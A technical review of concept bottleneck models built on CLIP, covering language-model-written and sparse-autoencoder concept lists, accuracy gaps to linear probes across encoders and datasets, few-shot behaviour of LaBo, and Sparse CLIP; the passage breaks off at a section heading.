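CLIP removes the need to label images with concepts by hand, because the image-text comparison it uses for zero-shot classification works for any phrase, not only for class names. The inner product of an image vector and the text vector for "webbed feet" gives a rough score for whether the image shows webbed feet. A list of phrases is therefore enough to score a whole dataset, and the remaining problem is where to get the list.

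### Concepts written by a language model

Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gets its list of concepts from GPT-3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reuses this step and describes it in detail. In response to three prompts per class, GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter then drops phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. Without the check against class names, the model could explain a prediction of "tabby cat" with the concept "tabby cat".

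Next, a linear layer learns to reproduce CLIP's concept scores from the features of the backbone, which can be any image encoder. For concept j, let c_j be the list of CLIP's scores over the training images and q_j the list of the layer's own scores. Training maximises

cos(q_j³, c_j³),

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing turns scores of 3 and 1 into 27 and 1, so the images that show a concept most strongly dominate the comparison. A final linear layer with few non-zero weights then predicts the class.

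GPT-3 writes the list of concepts without seeing any images. Gong and colleagues point out that such lists can include things no photograph shows, like the taste of a food. CLIP may also be unable to detect some visible concepts.

Two other methods from the same period start from written concepts. LaBo, which is also aimed at tasks with few labelled images, collects candidate descriptions of each class from GPT-3 and selects a varied subset that helps separate the classes. CDM (Concept Discovery Models) uses CLIP's similarity scores directly and learns which concepts to use for each image.

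### Concepts found first and named afterwards

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. Their model, DN-CBM, first finds directions that CLIP already uses and then looks for words to describe them. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a few active entries in a much longer vector. For a CLIP image vector z, the autoencoder computes

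s = ReLU(W_E z) and ẑ = W_D s,

and training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of s).

The first term keeps the reconstruction ẑ close to the original, and the second pushes most entries of s to zero. For CLIP's ResNet-50, z has 1,024 numbers and s has 8,192. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a general collection of captioned web images, and reused it for every classification task.

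Each entry of s has a column in W_D, the vector that the entry adds to the reconstruction. DN-CBM names the entry after the word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to this column, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. The name depends on this vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, two entries that responded to bridges received the names "prague" and "lisbon". In a survey with 22 responses, people found a common theme more often in entries whose column lay close to a word's embedding. Entries with a poor match often had no clear theme.

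The last step is to train a linear classifier on s. Rao and colleagues trained a version with five concepts per class to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Deleting the concepts that did not describe birds, such as "forest" and "beach", raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% on test photographs with mixed backgrounds.

### The ImageNet gap on three CLIP encoders

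Rao and colleagues compared these methods on up to three CLIP encoders. Each cell below gives the accuracy gap to the linear probe in percentage points, followed by the relative excess error. They did not run Label-free CBM on ViT-L/14 because that method's concept scores come from the smaller ViT-B/16.

| Method | ResNet-50 (probe 73.3%) | ViT-B/16 (probe 80.2%) | ViT-L/14 (probe 83.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
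| Label-free CBM | 5.8 (21.7%) | 4.8 (24.2%) | – |
| LaBo | 4.4 (16.5%) | 1.3 (6.6%) | −0.1 (−0.6%) |
| CDM | 1.1 (4.1%) | 0.9 (4.5%) | 0.5 (3.1%) |
| DN-CBM | 0.4 (1.5%) | 0.7 (3.5%) | 0.3 (1.9%) |

Only LaBo's accuracy gap to the probe narrows by a wide margin. Label-free CBM's gap shrinks by one percentage point, but its relative excess error rises because its error falls by a smaller proportion than the probe's. DN-CBM's gap changes by at most 0.4 percentage points, and each gap has an unpaired standard error of about 0.25 points, so its results show no clear trend.

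The encoders also differ in more than size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that produces 1,024 features, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer that produces 512. Comparing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 is a better test of size because both are transformers with the same pretraining data, although the larger one cuts images into slightly smaller patches. All three methods with results for these two encoders improve on both measures with the larger one. LaBo's improvement may be partly an artefact, since Rao and colleagues ran it themselves on the two smaller encoders but took the ViT-L/14 figure from the original LaBo paper.

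In these results from 2022 to 2024, the best concept bottlenecks came within one percentage point of CLIP's linear probe on ImageNet. CDM and DN-CBM nearly closed the gap even on the smallest encoder, so better methods account for more of the progress than larger encoders do.

### Accuracy with about 30 concepts per class

A prediction that draws on thousands of concepts is hard to interpret, and DN-CBM's accuracies were measured without a firm limit on the number of concepts. Rao and colleagues tried three strengths of the sparsity penalty on the classifier's weights, including zero, and kept the most accurate version. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) instead compared methods at an average of about 30 non-zero concept weights per class, a limit that also reduces leakage.

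Flexible CBM starts with the same concept scores as Label-free CBM. It replaces the fixed table of weights with a small network that takes a concept's text embedding and outputs that concept's weight for every class. A step called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold from the weights and sets any negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

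The black box in the next table is an unrestricted linear classifier on the same encoder.

| Dataset | Gap, ResNet-50 (points) | Gap, ViT-L/14 (points) | Relative excess error, ResNet-50 | Relative excess error, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 26% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 18% | 26% |
| CUB | 7.5 | 4.7 | 26% | 32% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 4.2 | 4.3 | 9% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 6.8 | 3.5 | 25% | 22% |

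The accuracy gap in percentage points narrows on four of the five datasets, but the relative excess error falls only on ImageNet. On the other four, the larger encoder reduces the black box's error by a larger proportion than the interpretable model's.

Much of the loss seems to come from the limit on the number of weights. When Du and colleagues applied a similar limit to a linear classifier on ViT-L/14's raw features, ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.0%. Flexible CBM reached 80.6%. Thirty named concepts therefore carried more information about the class than thirty raw features, probably because there are far more concepts to choose from.

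Because the weights come from text embeddings, a user can swap in a new concept list without retraining, but accuracy drops sharply. With concepts from the language model DeepSeek-V3, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.6% to 51.7% on ViT-L/14 and from 66.3% to 29.2% on ResNet-50. ViT-L/14, the larger encoder, lost less accuracy on ImageNet, but on CUB it fell from 80.5% to 23.1%. Du and colleagues report that one pass of further training recovers much of the loss.

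### The size of the concept bank

A larger set of concepts, or concept bank, can preserve more of the image embedding. The concept layer maps an embedding z with d numbers to m scores, W_C z. If m is at least d and the concept directions span the embedding space, z can be recovered from the scores, so the final layer can reproduce any linear probe on z exactly. Shi and colleagues note that this works even with random concept directions, so high accuracy with a large bank is no evidence that the concept names are right.

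In practice, the gap can persist well beyond that size. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) varied DCBM's concept bank on CLIP's ViT-B/16. DCBM cuts training images into segments, groups similar segments and keeps one from each group as a concept. A linear probe on the same embeddings scored 79.7% on ImageNet.

| Concepts in the bank | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
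|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.2% | 19.5 | 96% |
| 256 | 64.1% | 15.6 | 77% |
| 512 | 67.0% | 12.7 | 63% |
| 1,024 | 68.5% | 11.2 | 55% |
| 2,048 | 69.8% | 9.9 | 49% |

Each doubling of the concept bank adds less accuracy than the one before, from 3.9 points at first to 1.3 at the end. The embedding has only 512 numbers, so a bank of 2,048 concepts could in principle preserve all of it. However, DCBM passes its scores through a softmax, which leaves them almost equal, and penalizes large classifier weights. Making the penalty ten times stronger cut accuracy at 2,048 concepts to 48.6%, so the training settings matter as much as the bank. Label-free CBM, with 4,589 concepts and no softmax, scored 75.5%, 4.2 points below the probe. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting once, on one encoder, so their results don't show whether larger encoders need larger banks.

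Easier tasks need fewer concepts. DCBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, stopped improving by 512 concepts, at 94.8%. The accuracy of Gong and colleagues' model, PCBM-ReD, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. PCBM-ReD probably needs so few because it selects concepts for how well they jointly reconstruct CLIP's embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment tested models on images with faults such as noise, blur, fog and missing pixels. At medium severity, Label-free CBM's gap to the probe on ImageNet changed little, from 4.2 to 3.5 points. On CUB, it grew from 6.3 to 19.4 points, and DCBM's grew from 5.6 to 24.0. A small gap on clean bird photographs may therefore poorly predict the gap in real use.

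### Zero-shot classification and retrieval through concepts

The models above have a fixed list of classes. MM-CBM, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, accepts any text by adding a concept layer to each of CLIP's two encoders. An image and a phrase each become a list of non-negative concept scores, a and b, and the model compares them by

Σ_j a_j b_j / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution to the match. For the query "The image shows crane, the animal", the model retrieved a photograph of the bird. The three concepts that contributed most were "cranes", "wild animals" and "lobster", though "lobster" makes less sense than the other two.

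Both CLIP encoders stay frozen. The training labels for the image side come from an object detector, which searches each picture for the concepts of its class, and those for the text side come from a sentence-similarity model. For the zero-shot tests, Shi and colleagues trained the two layers on CC12M, another set of captioned web images, with a general list of 15,000 concepts. For the supervised tests, they trained on the target dataset with concepts written for its classes and included only the five largest terms in the sum. The encoder was ViT-L/14 in all tests.

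| Dataset | CLIP zero-shot | MM-CBM zero-shot | Gap (points) | CLIP linear probe | MM-CBM supervised | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.3% | 0.9 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 75.7% | 2.2 | 87.5% | 84.1% | 3.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 55.3% | 50.2% | 5.1 | 82.1% | 75.6% | 6.5 |
| Food-101 | 92.9% | 84.3% | 8.6 | 95.2% | 93.4% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% | 9.2 | 83.9% | 81.9% | 2.0 |
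| Pets | 93.5% | 76.6% | 16.9 | 95.1% | 91.2% | 3.9 |
| CUB | 62.3% | 36.3% | 26.0 | 84.5% | 75.0% | 9.5 |

The largest zero-shot accuracy losses are on bird species and pet breeds. Training on the target dataset recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the gap is still largest on CUB, the bird dataset.

With supervised training on CLIP's ResNet-50, MM-CBM scored 70.5% on ImageNet, 2.8 points below the probe's 73.3% in Rao and colleagues' comparison. On ViT-L/14, the gap is smaller, at 2.0 points, but the relative excess error is slightly higher, at 12% rather than 11%. MM-CBM chooses its five concepts separately for each image-class pair, so a class can draw on many more than five across a dataset.

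In retrieval tests, MM-CBM trails CLIP by more when it searches for captions than when it searches for photographs. Given a caption, it ranked the right photograph first 61.8% of the time on Flickr30k and 32.9% on MS COCO, 3.1 and 3.7 points behind CLIP. Given a photograph, it ranked a correct caption first 71.7% and 41.9% of the time, 13.6 and 14.4 points behind. Captions can differ in a relation or an abstract word, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the image side of the model, which learns from an object detector, responds mainly to concrete objects.

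### Tying each concept to a region of the image

A model can predict "red crown" correctly by looking at a bird's wing if the two usually occur together. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, address this with Evidence-Aligned CBM. Their model computes a map for each concept, with one value for each location p in the image:

e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c.

F(p) is the encoder's feature vector at location p, and w_c and b_c are the learned weights and constant for concept c. The concept's score is the average of its map, so a user can see exactly how much each location contributed.

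The model trains on images in which people have marked regions, such as a bird's crown. It learns to link the features of the marked crown to "crown", to keep positive evidence inside the marked region, and to lower the score more when noise and blur hide the crown than when they hide another part of the bird. After training, the model needs only the image.

| Dataset | Gap to linear probe, ResNet-50 (points) | Gap to linear probe, ViT-L/14 (points) |
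|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | −2.7 | −2.9 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| MonuMAI (architectural styles) | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | −31.1 | −15.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 12.8 | −1.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| Flower102 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Food-101 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Evidence-Aligned CBM beats the probe on most of these datasets, but the comparison is uneven because the model retrains the last block of the encoder and learns from concept labels and regions that the probe never receives. When Yan and colleagues froze that block on ViT-L/14, CUB accuracy fell to 75.5%, which is 8.9 points below the probe instead of 1.6 points above it. They do not report results for a black box with the same block retrained, which would be a better baseline.

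There is also no single trend with encoder size. With the larger encoder, the model improves relative to the probe on five datasets and worsens on three. The 14-point change on CUB may partly reflect training difficulties with ResNet-50. Joint CBM, which also learns concepts and classes together, scored only 3.5% on CUB with that encoder.

Region training had almost no effect on accuracy. On CUB with ViT-L/14, the model scored 86.2% without it and 85.9% with it. Yan and colleagues also found that a concept's strongest evidence fell in or near the right region 17.8% of the time without region training and 98.4% of the time with it. The test is lenient because the region only has to touch a 90 × 90-pixel window around the peak. Even so, models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in whether a concept such as "crown" refers to that part of the bird.

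### Why fine-grained tasks keep a gap

CUB is the hardest case for most of these methods, and larger encoders have helped only partly. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the hand-labelled design's gap to the probe falls from 6.8 points on ResNet-50 to 4.6 on ViT-L/14, but its relative excess error rises from 21% to 30%. Label-free CBM's gap falls from 10.1 to 8.3 points, while its relative excess error rises from 31% to 53%. Of the 13 concept bottlenecks they tested, ten had a smaller gap on ViT-L/14, but eight had a larger relative excess error. A likely reason is that a larger encoder picks up finer details, which a concept layer, unlike a probe, can use only if its list includes a concept for them.

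General concept lists often lack such details. Rao and colleagues found no concepts for bird body parts in DN-CBM, which they attribute to the size and content of CC3M. Web captions tend to mention a bird, and perhaps its type, but rarely details such as the colour of its throat. Shi and colleagues suggest that the same kind of shortage partly explains MM-CBM's 26-point loss on CUB.

A concept bottleneck can still misclassify images if the right concept is on the list but the model scores it badly. Two species of tern may share nearly every attribute except bill colour. If bill colour is the only listed difference and the model gets it right in 90% of photographs, it will confuse the two species in the other 10%, however well it scores the other concepts. A probe could still separate them using a detail that isn't on the list.

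Bird attributes do seem hard to score. Yan and colleagues measured how well each concept's score ranks images that have the concept above images that don't, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their own model had the best result on both datasets, with 32.1 on CUB and 88.4 on the everyday objects of PACO-LVIS. The two figures are not strictly comparable because rare attributes lower this measure, but a model that names the right bird 86% of the time evidently does so with quite unreliable attribute scores.

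Shi and colleagues raised the scores of concepts labelled as present, which lifted MM-CBM's accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%, close to the linear probe's. In training, those labels come from a detector that searches only for the concepts of the correct class. If the test labels come from the same procedure, they contain information about the correct class, and the gain overstates what better concept detection could achieve.

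The gap can disappear when the concepts define the classes completely. Each FunnyBirds class is a particular combination of beak, wings, feet and other parts, and the concepts name those parts, whereas no such complete list exists for real species. On FunnyBirds, Evidence-Aligned CBM beat the probe by 3.0 points even with the encoder fully frozen.

PCBM-ReD avoids most of the accuracy loss on CUB by closely approximating CLIP's image embeddings. It writes each embedding as a weighted sum of concept text embeddings, discards the remainder and classifies the sum. With ViT-L/14, it scores 62.0% zero-shot, against 62.2% for CLIP, and 84.8% with supervised training, against 84.5% for the probe. With ResNet-50, it trails the probe by only 0.1 points. CLIP's embedding therefore contains the information needed to tell the birds apart, and a bottleneck can preserve it at either model size. But PCBM-ReD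 chooses its weights to reconstruct the embedding, so a concept that helps the reconstruction can receive a large weight even if the bird in the photograph lacks that feature.

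## How the amount of labelled data changes the gap

Most of the accuracies so far come from classifiers trained on every available label, about 1,280 images per class on ImageNet. Many real tasks have only a few labelled images per class, a setting known as few-shot learning. With one labelled image per class, the concept bottleneck LaBo beats a linear probe by almost 12 points on average, but the lead is gone by four images per class. Statistical theory predicts such a reversal when a constraint narrows the choice of models, but most of LaBo's early lead seems to come from text about the classes, which the probe doesn't receive.

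### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues divide a trained model's error rate into two parts. The approximation error, R*(H), is the lowest error rate that any model in the set H can reach. The estimation error is the additional error that comes from choosing a model using a limited sample. More labels shrink only the estimation error, which is also the only part that an interpretability constraint can reduce.

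For two-class problems, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m).

Here m is the number of labelled images and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of images that the models in H can label in every possible way. Removing models from H cannot increase d, so the bound for the constrained set is no higher. Quadrupling m halves both bounds.

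In an invented example, a black box trained on n labelled images per class has an error rate of 12 + 48/√n per cent, and an interpretable model trained on the same number has an error rate of 15 + 36/√n per cent.

| Images per class | Black-box error | Interpretable error | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| 4 | 36% | 33% | −3 |
| 16 | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| 64 | 18% | 19.5% | 1.5 |
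| 256 | 15% | 17.25% | 2.25 |

The interpretable model leads until 16 images per class, then falls behind, and the gap approaches 3 points as images are added. If a better encoder halved that eventual gap and changed nothing else, the interpretable model would lead until 64 images per class. But a better encoder might also reduce the black box's estimation error, which would end the lead sooner.

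An interpretability constraint doesn't always help when labels are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if the best model in a set makes almost no mistakes, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of labelled examples. If only the black-box set contains such a model, the black box may soon have the lower estimation error as well.

### How LaBo builds its bottleneck

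*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduces LaBo, for tasks where nobody has written a list of concepts. GPT-3 produces 500 sentences about each class in response to five prompts about its general look, colour, pattern and shape. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and text-matching rules remove the class names.

LaBo then selects 50 phrases per class. It adds them one at a time, each time taking the phrase that most increases

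α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ (similarity of each candidate phrase to the nearest selected phrase).

The first sum runs over the selected phrases and the second over all the candidates for the class. D(c) measures how well phrase c separates the classes. To calculate it, LaBo averages CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, and converts the averages into shares p that add up to 1. D(c) is the sum of p log p. With two classes, an even split gives −0.69 and a 90–10 split gives −0.33, so a phrase that favours one class scores higher. The second sum is larger when the selected phrases are more varied, which keeps all 50 from describing the same feature.

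The final layer combines CLIP's scores for all the phrases. Each class's weights pass through a softmax, so the score for a class is the image's similarity to a weighted average of phrase vectors. Before training, the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for a class get a higher weight for that class. On ImageNet, this layer has 50 million weights, about 50 times as many as a linear probe, but it is more restricted because no weight can be negative. For example, LaBo cannot subtract from the score for "puffin" when an image shows striped wings.

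Dziugaite and colleagues assume that the set of interpretable models does not depend on the training sample. LaBo selects its phrases using training images, so the theory is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 across 11 datasets, which cover everyday objects, food, aircraft, flowers, birds, human actions, textures, skin lesions and satellite photographs.

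| Images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 63.4% | −11.7 | −24% |
| 2 | 65.1% | 68.1% | −3.0 | −9% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 72.1% | 0.3 | 1% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 76.2% | 1.2 | 5% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 79.1% | 2.4 | 13% |
| All | 87.4% | 85.7% | 1.7 | 13% |

LaBo's average lead disappears between two and four images per class. From 16 images per class to the full training sets, the gap narrows by 0.8 points, but LaBo's relative excess error stays at 13%, so it is not really catching up. The full training sets vary widely in size, from about 20 images per class on CUB to about 1,280 on ImageNet.

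With one image per class, LaBo leads by 28.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.7 on Food-101, but trails by 6.0 on flowers. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result on flowers to GPT-3, which often described them using facts that no photograph shows, such as "member of the daisy family". With four images per class, LaBo still leads on six of the 11 datasets. With 16, it trails on all of them. With the full data, it ties on ImageNet and trails on the rest.

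Results on individual datasets are noisy when the training set is this small. On the skin-lesion dataset, which has seven classes, the probe's accuracy falls from 55.3% with two images per class to 44.5% with four. The choice of images evidently affects accuracy a great deal, so the averages over 11 datasets are more reliable.

In the little evidence available on encoder size, the number of labels changes LaBo's standing far more than the choice between ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. On CUB with ViT-B/32, LaBo led by 6.7 points at one image per class and 0.3 at five, but trailed by 3.7 with all the labels. With ViT-L/14, it led by 6.5 at one image but already trailed by 1.6 at four, and by 2.6 with all the labels. The full-data gap is smaller with the larger encoder, but the relative excess error is slightly higher, at 17% instead of 15%. On five other datasets at 16 images per class,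 the average gap also falls with the larger encoder, from 2.1 to 1.6 points, while the relative excess error rises from 8% to 9%.

### Later few-shot bottlenecks

*Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun and colleagues, 2024) introduces CDL, which changes where the concepts come from. CDL finds objects in CC3M captions and asks a language model for each object's visual features. It keeps a concept if CLIP tends to detect it in the images whose captions imply it, according to the language model. CDL beat LaBo in few-shot tests, most clearly with the fewest images. Those tests did not include a linear probe, so they don't show whether better concepts make the lead over linear probes last longer.

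Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, did include a probe, but only at 16 images per class. Their model, ALBM, describes every class by the same list of attributes, such as beak, size and colour, and scores each class only on its own descriptions. They trained it with ViT-L/14 on half the classes of each dataset. Its accuracy was below the probe's by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on ImageNet, 6.9 on flowers, 12.0 on CIFAR-100 and 12.2 on aircraft. These gaps are consistent with LaBo's deficit at the same number of images.

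The exception was the bird dataset CUB, where ALBM led by 5.5 points. ALBM also learns extra input vectors for the image encoder, one for each attribute, to draw out finer details. The probe lacked these vectors, so ALBM's lead on CUB may come from better features and is weak evidence about the effect of the constraint.

### The constraint or the text?

LaBo's lead with few labels may arise because the constraint reduces estimation error, as the theory suggests, or because LaBo has more information. An ordinary linear probe doesn't use the class names, whereas LaBo starts with GPT-3's descriptions of the classes and the associations CLIP has learned between text and images.

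Yang and colleagues' experiments with smaller versions of GPT-3 support the second explanation. With one image per class on ImageNet, LaBo scored 51.1% using phrases from the 175-billion-parameter version and 43.1% using phrases from the 2.7-billion-parameter version. The probe scored 42.3%. The constraint had the same form in both cases, but the weaker text removed most of LaBo's lead over the probe. At 16 images per class, the two versions of LaBo were only 0.2 points apart.

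Tightening the constraint did not help either. When LaBo used one phrase per class instead of 50, its average accuracy at one image per class fell from 63.0% to 41.9%, about ten points below the probe. A shorter list also contains less information about the classes, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. But any benefit from a narrower set of models was much smaller than the loss from having less text.

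One result does suggest that the constraint matters. Without the softmax, LaBo's weights can take any value, and accuracy at one image per class fell from 63.0% to 52.7%, close to the probe's. The softmax keeps each class vector within the range of the phrase vectors, which probably prevents a single unusual photograph from pulling it too far. However, removing the softmax also lowered full-data accuracy, from 85.7% to 81.3%. Unrestricted weights can reproduce anything the softmax version can, so training must have failed to find the best ones, and the same failure could explain some of the loss at one image per class.

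### A black box that starts from class names

A linear probe can also use text if its training starts from the weights of CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which are the text vectors of the class names, instead of from random weights. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) compared the two starting points on CLIP's ResNet-50, averaging over 11 datasets. Zero-shot accuracy was 57.7%.

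| Images per class | Random start | Text start | Text start with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 61.3% | 62.8% |
| 2 | 41.9% | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| 8 | 60.8% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

Starting from text adds 30.9 points at one image per class and 6.8 at 16 in a model with no interpretability constraint. These gains are not directly comparable with LaBo's because the encoder differs and only six of the datasets are the same.

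The last column adds a penalty for each class, λ‖w − t‖², which grows as the class's weights w move away from its text vector t. The penalty isn't meant to make the model interpretable, so it gives some idea of how much a constraint helps once the text is in use. The average benefit is small, falling from 1.5 points at one image per class to 0.2 at 16, although on ImageNet it was 4.0 points at 16 images per class.

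The advantage of a text start shrinks as labels accumulate, but it does not become a deficit. In *ELEVATER*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested both starts on 20 datasets with ViT-B/32. The text start led by 7.3 points at five images per class, 1.7 at 20 and 0.8 at 50, and the two were level with full data. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023) describes the same convergence on ImageNet. Unlike starting weights, LaBo's constraint limits where training can end up, which probably explains why LaBo finishes 1.7 points behind.

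A difference in inputs may also explain part of those 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues' probe uses CLIP's features before the final projection into the space that images and text share, while LaBo has to use the projected ones. In Li and colleagues' full-data tests, a probe on the unprojected features was 0.6 points more accurate.

Yang and colleagues did not test a probe initialised from text embeddings at one image per class. But before its first training step, such a probe is equivalent to zero-shot CLIP, and Zang and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy with ViT-L/14 on seven of LaBo's datasets. The two papers' test splits differ slightly on some of these datasets.

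| Dataset | Linear probe, 1 image | LaBo, 1 image | Zero-shot CLIP, no images | Images per class before LaBo beats zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.3% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 16 |
| Food-101 | 57.8% | 80.4% | 91.8% | All |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 91.1% | 96.2% | All |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 16 |
| CUB | 47.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 2 |
| Flowers | 88.1% | 82.1% | 77.4% | 1 |
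| Aircraft | 28.3% | 32.7% | 36.1% | 2 |
| Average | 52.2% | 64.9% | 73.2% | – |

A black box with no labelled images beats one-image LaBo on six of the seven datasets, probably because LaBo removes the class names. When Zang and colleagues removed the names from zero-shot prompts, leaving only a language model's descriptions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 22.1% on ImageNet and from 63.5% to 5.3% on CUB. Keeping the names but shuffling the descriptions lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on CUB. CLIP may have seen many captioned photographs of a given bird, although *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the details of its training data are unknown. LaBo doesn't use what CLIP has learned about class names, so that its explanations don't simply repeat them.

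A text-started probe would therefore probably remove LaBo's few-shot lead. In Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments, training such a probe on one image per class raised its average accuracy 3.6 points above zero-shot. If such training didn't lower accuracy on these seven datasets, LaBo would trail the probe by at least 8.3 points at one image per class, a relative excess error of 31%. With all the labels, the starting weights hardly matter, and LaBo trails by 1.1 points on the same datasets, a relative excess error of 9%. More labels would therefore narrow the gap between LaBo and a black box that also uses the class names, even though they turn LaBo's lead over an ordinary probe into a deficit.

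## Training CLIP with sparse features from the start

Sparse CLIP, developed at Meta and the University of Oxford, builds nameable features into CLIP during pretraining, whereas concept bottlenecks such as DN-CBM look for them in a trained CLIP model. The sparsity constraint applies to the output layer of both encoders, so it can influence everything they learn, and it needs no labels beyond the captions CLIP already uses. Qin and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on average across several classification tests, but accuracy fell on ImageNet and caption retrieval got worse.

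### CLIP's loss and rotated features

For image i in a batch of N image-text pairs, CLIP's contrastive loss is

−log [exp(s × cos(x_i, t_i)) / Σ_k exp(s × cos(x_i, t_k))].

Here x_i is the image's vector, t_i is the vector of its own caption, and the sum runs over all N captions. The loss is low when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. CLIP averages this loss with the same loss computed for each caption against all the images. The logit scale s magnifies differences between cosines. If an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with another, its own caption gets about 148 times (e^5) the weight of the other at s = 50, but only about 7 times (e^2) at s = 20.

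Because the loss depends only on cosines, rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* as an important reason why single features of contrastive models are hard to interpret. Suppose two dog photographs have the vector (1, 0) and a boat photograph has (0, 1), so that the first feature means "dog" and the second "boat". A rotation by 45 degrees turns these vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarities stay the same, but each feature is now nonzero for both dogs and boats. Requiring features to be non-negative excludes the rotated version.

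### Why non-negative features become sparse

The similarity of two vectors is a sum of products, one for each feature. If features can be negative, these products can cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though both features are active in both vectors. With non-negative features, the similarity is zero only if no feature is active in both vectors. Training pushes mismatched images and captions towards low similarity, so the model has to switch features off where they don't apply.

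An older technique, non-negative matrix factorization, works on the same principle. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables, and on photographs of faces it tends to find recognisable parts. To connect it with contrastive learning, let A be a table that records how often each image occurs with each caption, suitably rescaled. For a variant of the contrastive loss called the spectral loss, training is equivalent to minimising

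‖A − F_V F_Lᵀ‖²,

where F_V has one row of features per image and F_L one row per caption. If both must be non-negative, this is non-negative matrix factorization. For the image-only version, Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the features, provided that every underlying category has at least one example that belongs to it alone. CLIP uses a different loss from the spectral one, so the theory makes sparse features plausible without guaranteeing them.

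Wang and colleagues tested the idea on models that learn from images alone and left CLIP to later work. About 90% of the features were zero for any one image. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear probe scored 68.9% on the non-negative features and 66.8% on ordinary ones. The score was still 68.9% when the probe used only the 512 most active of the 2,048 features.

### The small-scale study

Sparse CLIP applies ReLU to the output of each CLIP encoder, so that no feature is negative, and makes the output vector many times longer. Qin and colleagues first added parts of a sparse autoencoder, including the reconstruction loss, to CLIP's training, but found that these two changes were enough.

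The first experiments used small models (ViT-B/32) trained on 15 million image-text pairs. With the usual 512 outputs, adding ReLU lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Widening the output restored the accuracy, and most later experiments with small models used 16,384 outputs. The number of active features levelled off as the output widened, so the share of features that were active kept falling. Without ReLU, widening did not improve accuracy and every feature stayed active. Non-negative features need more room, probably because an ordinary feature can stand for one thing when positive and another when negative, whereas a non-negative feature has only one direction.

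Two more direct ways of forcing sparsity did worse: penalising the total activity of the features, and keeping only the 512 largest. Both cut the number of active features sharply from the beginning of training, while ReLU let it fall gradually. Qin and colleagues think the gradual fall leaves the model more capacity to learn. Lowering the upper limit on the logit scale s also made the features sparser, though the researchers can't fully explain why. Accuracy dropped substantially when the limit was 20.

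### The large run against a dense baseline

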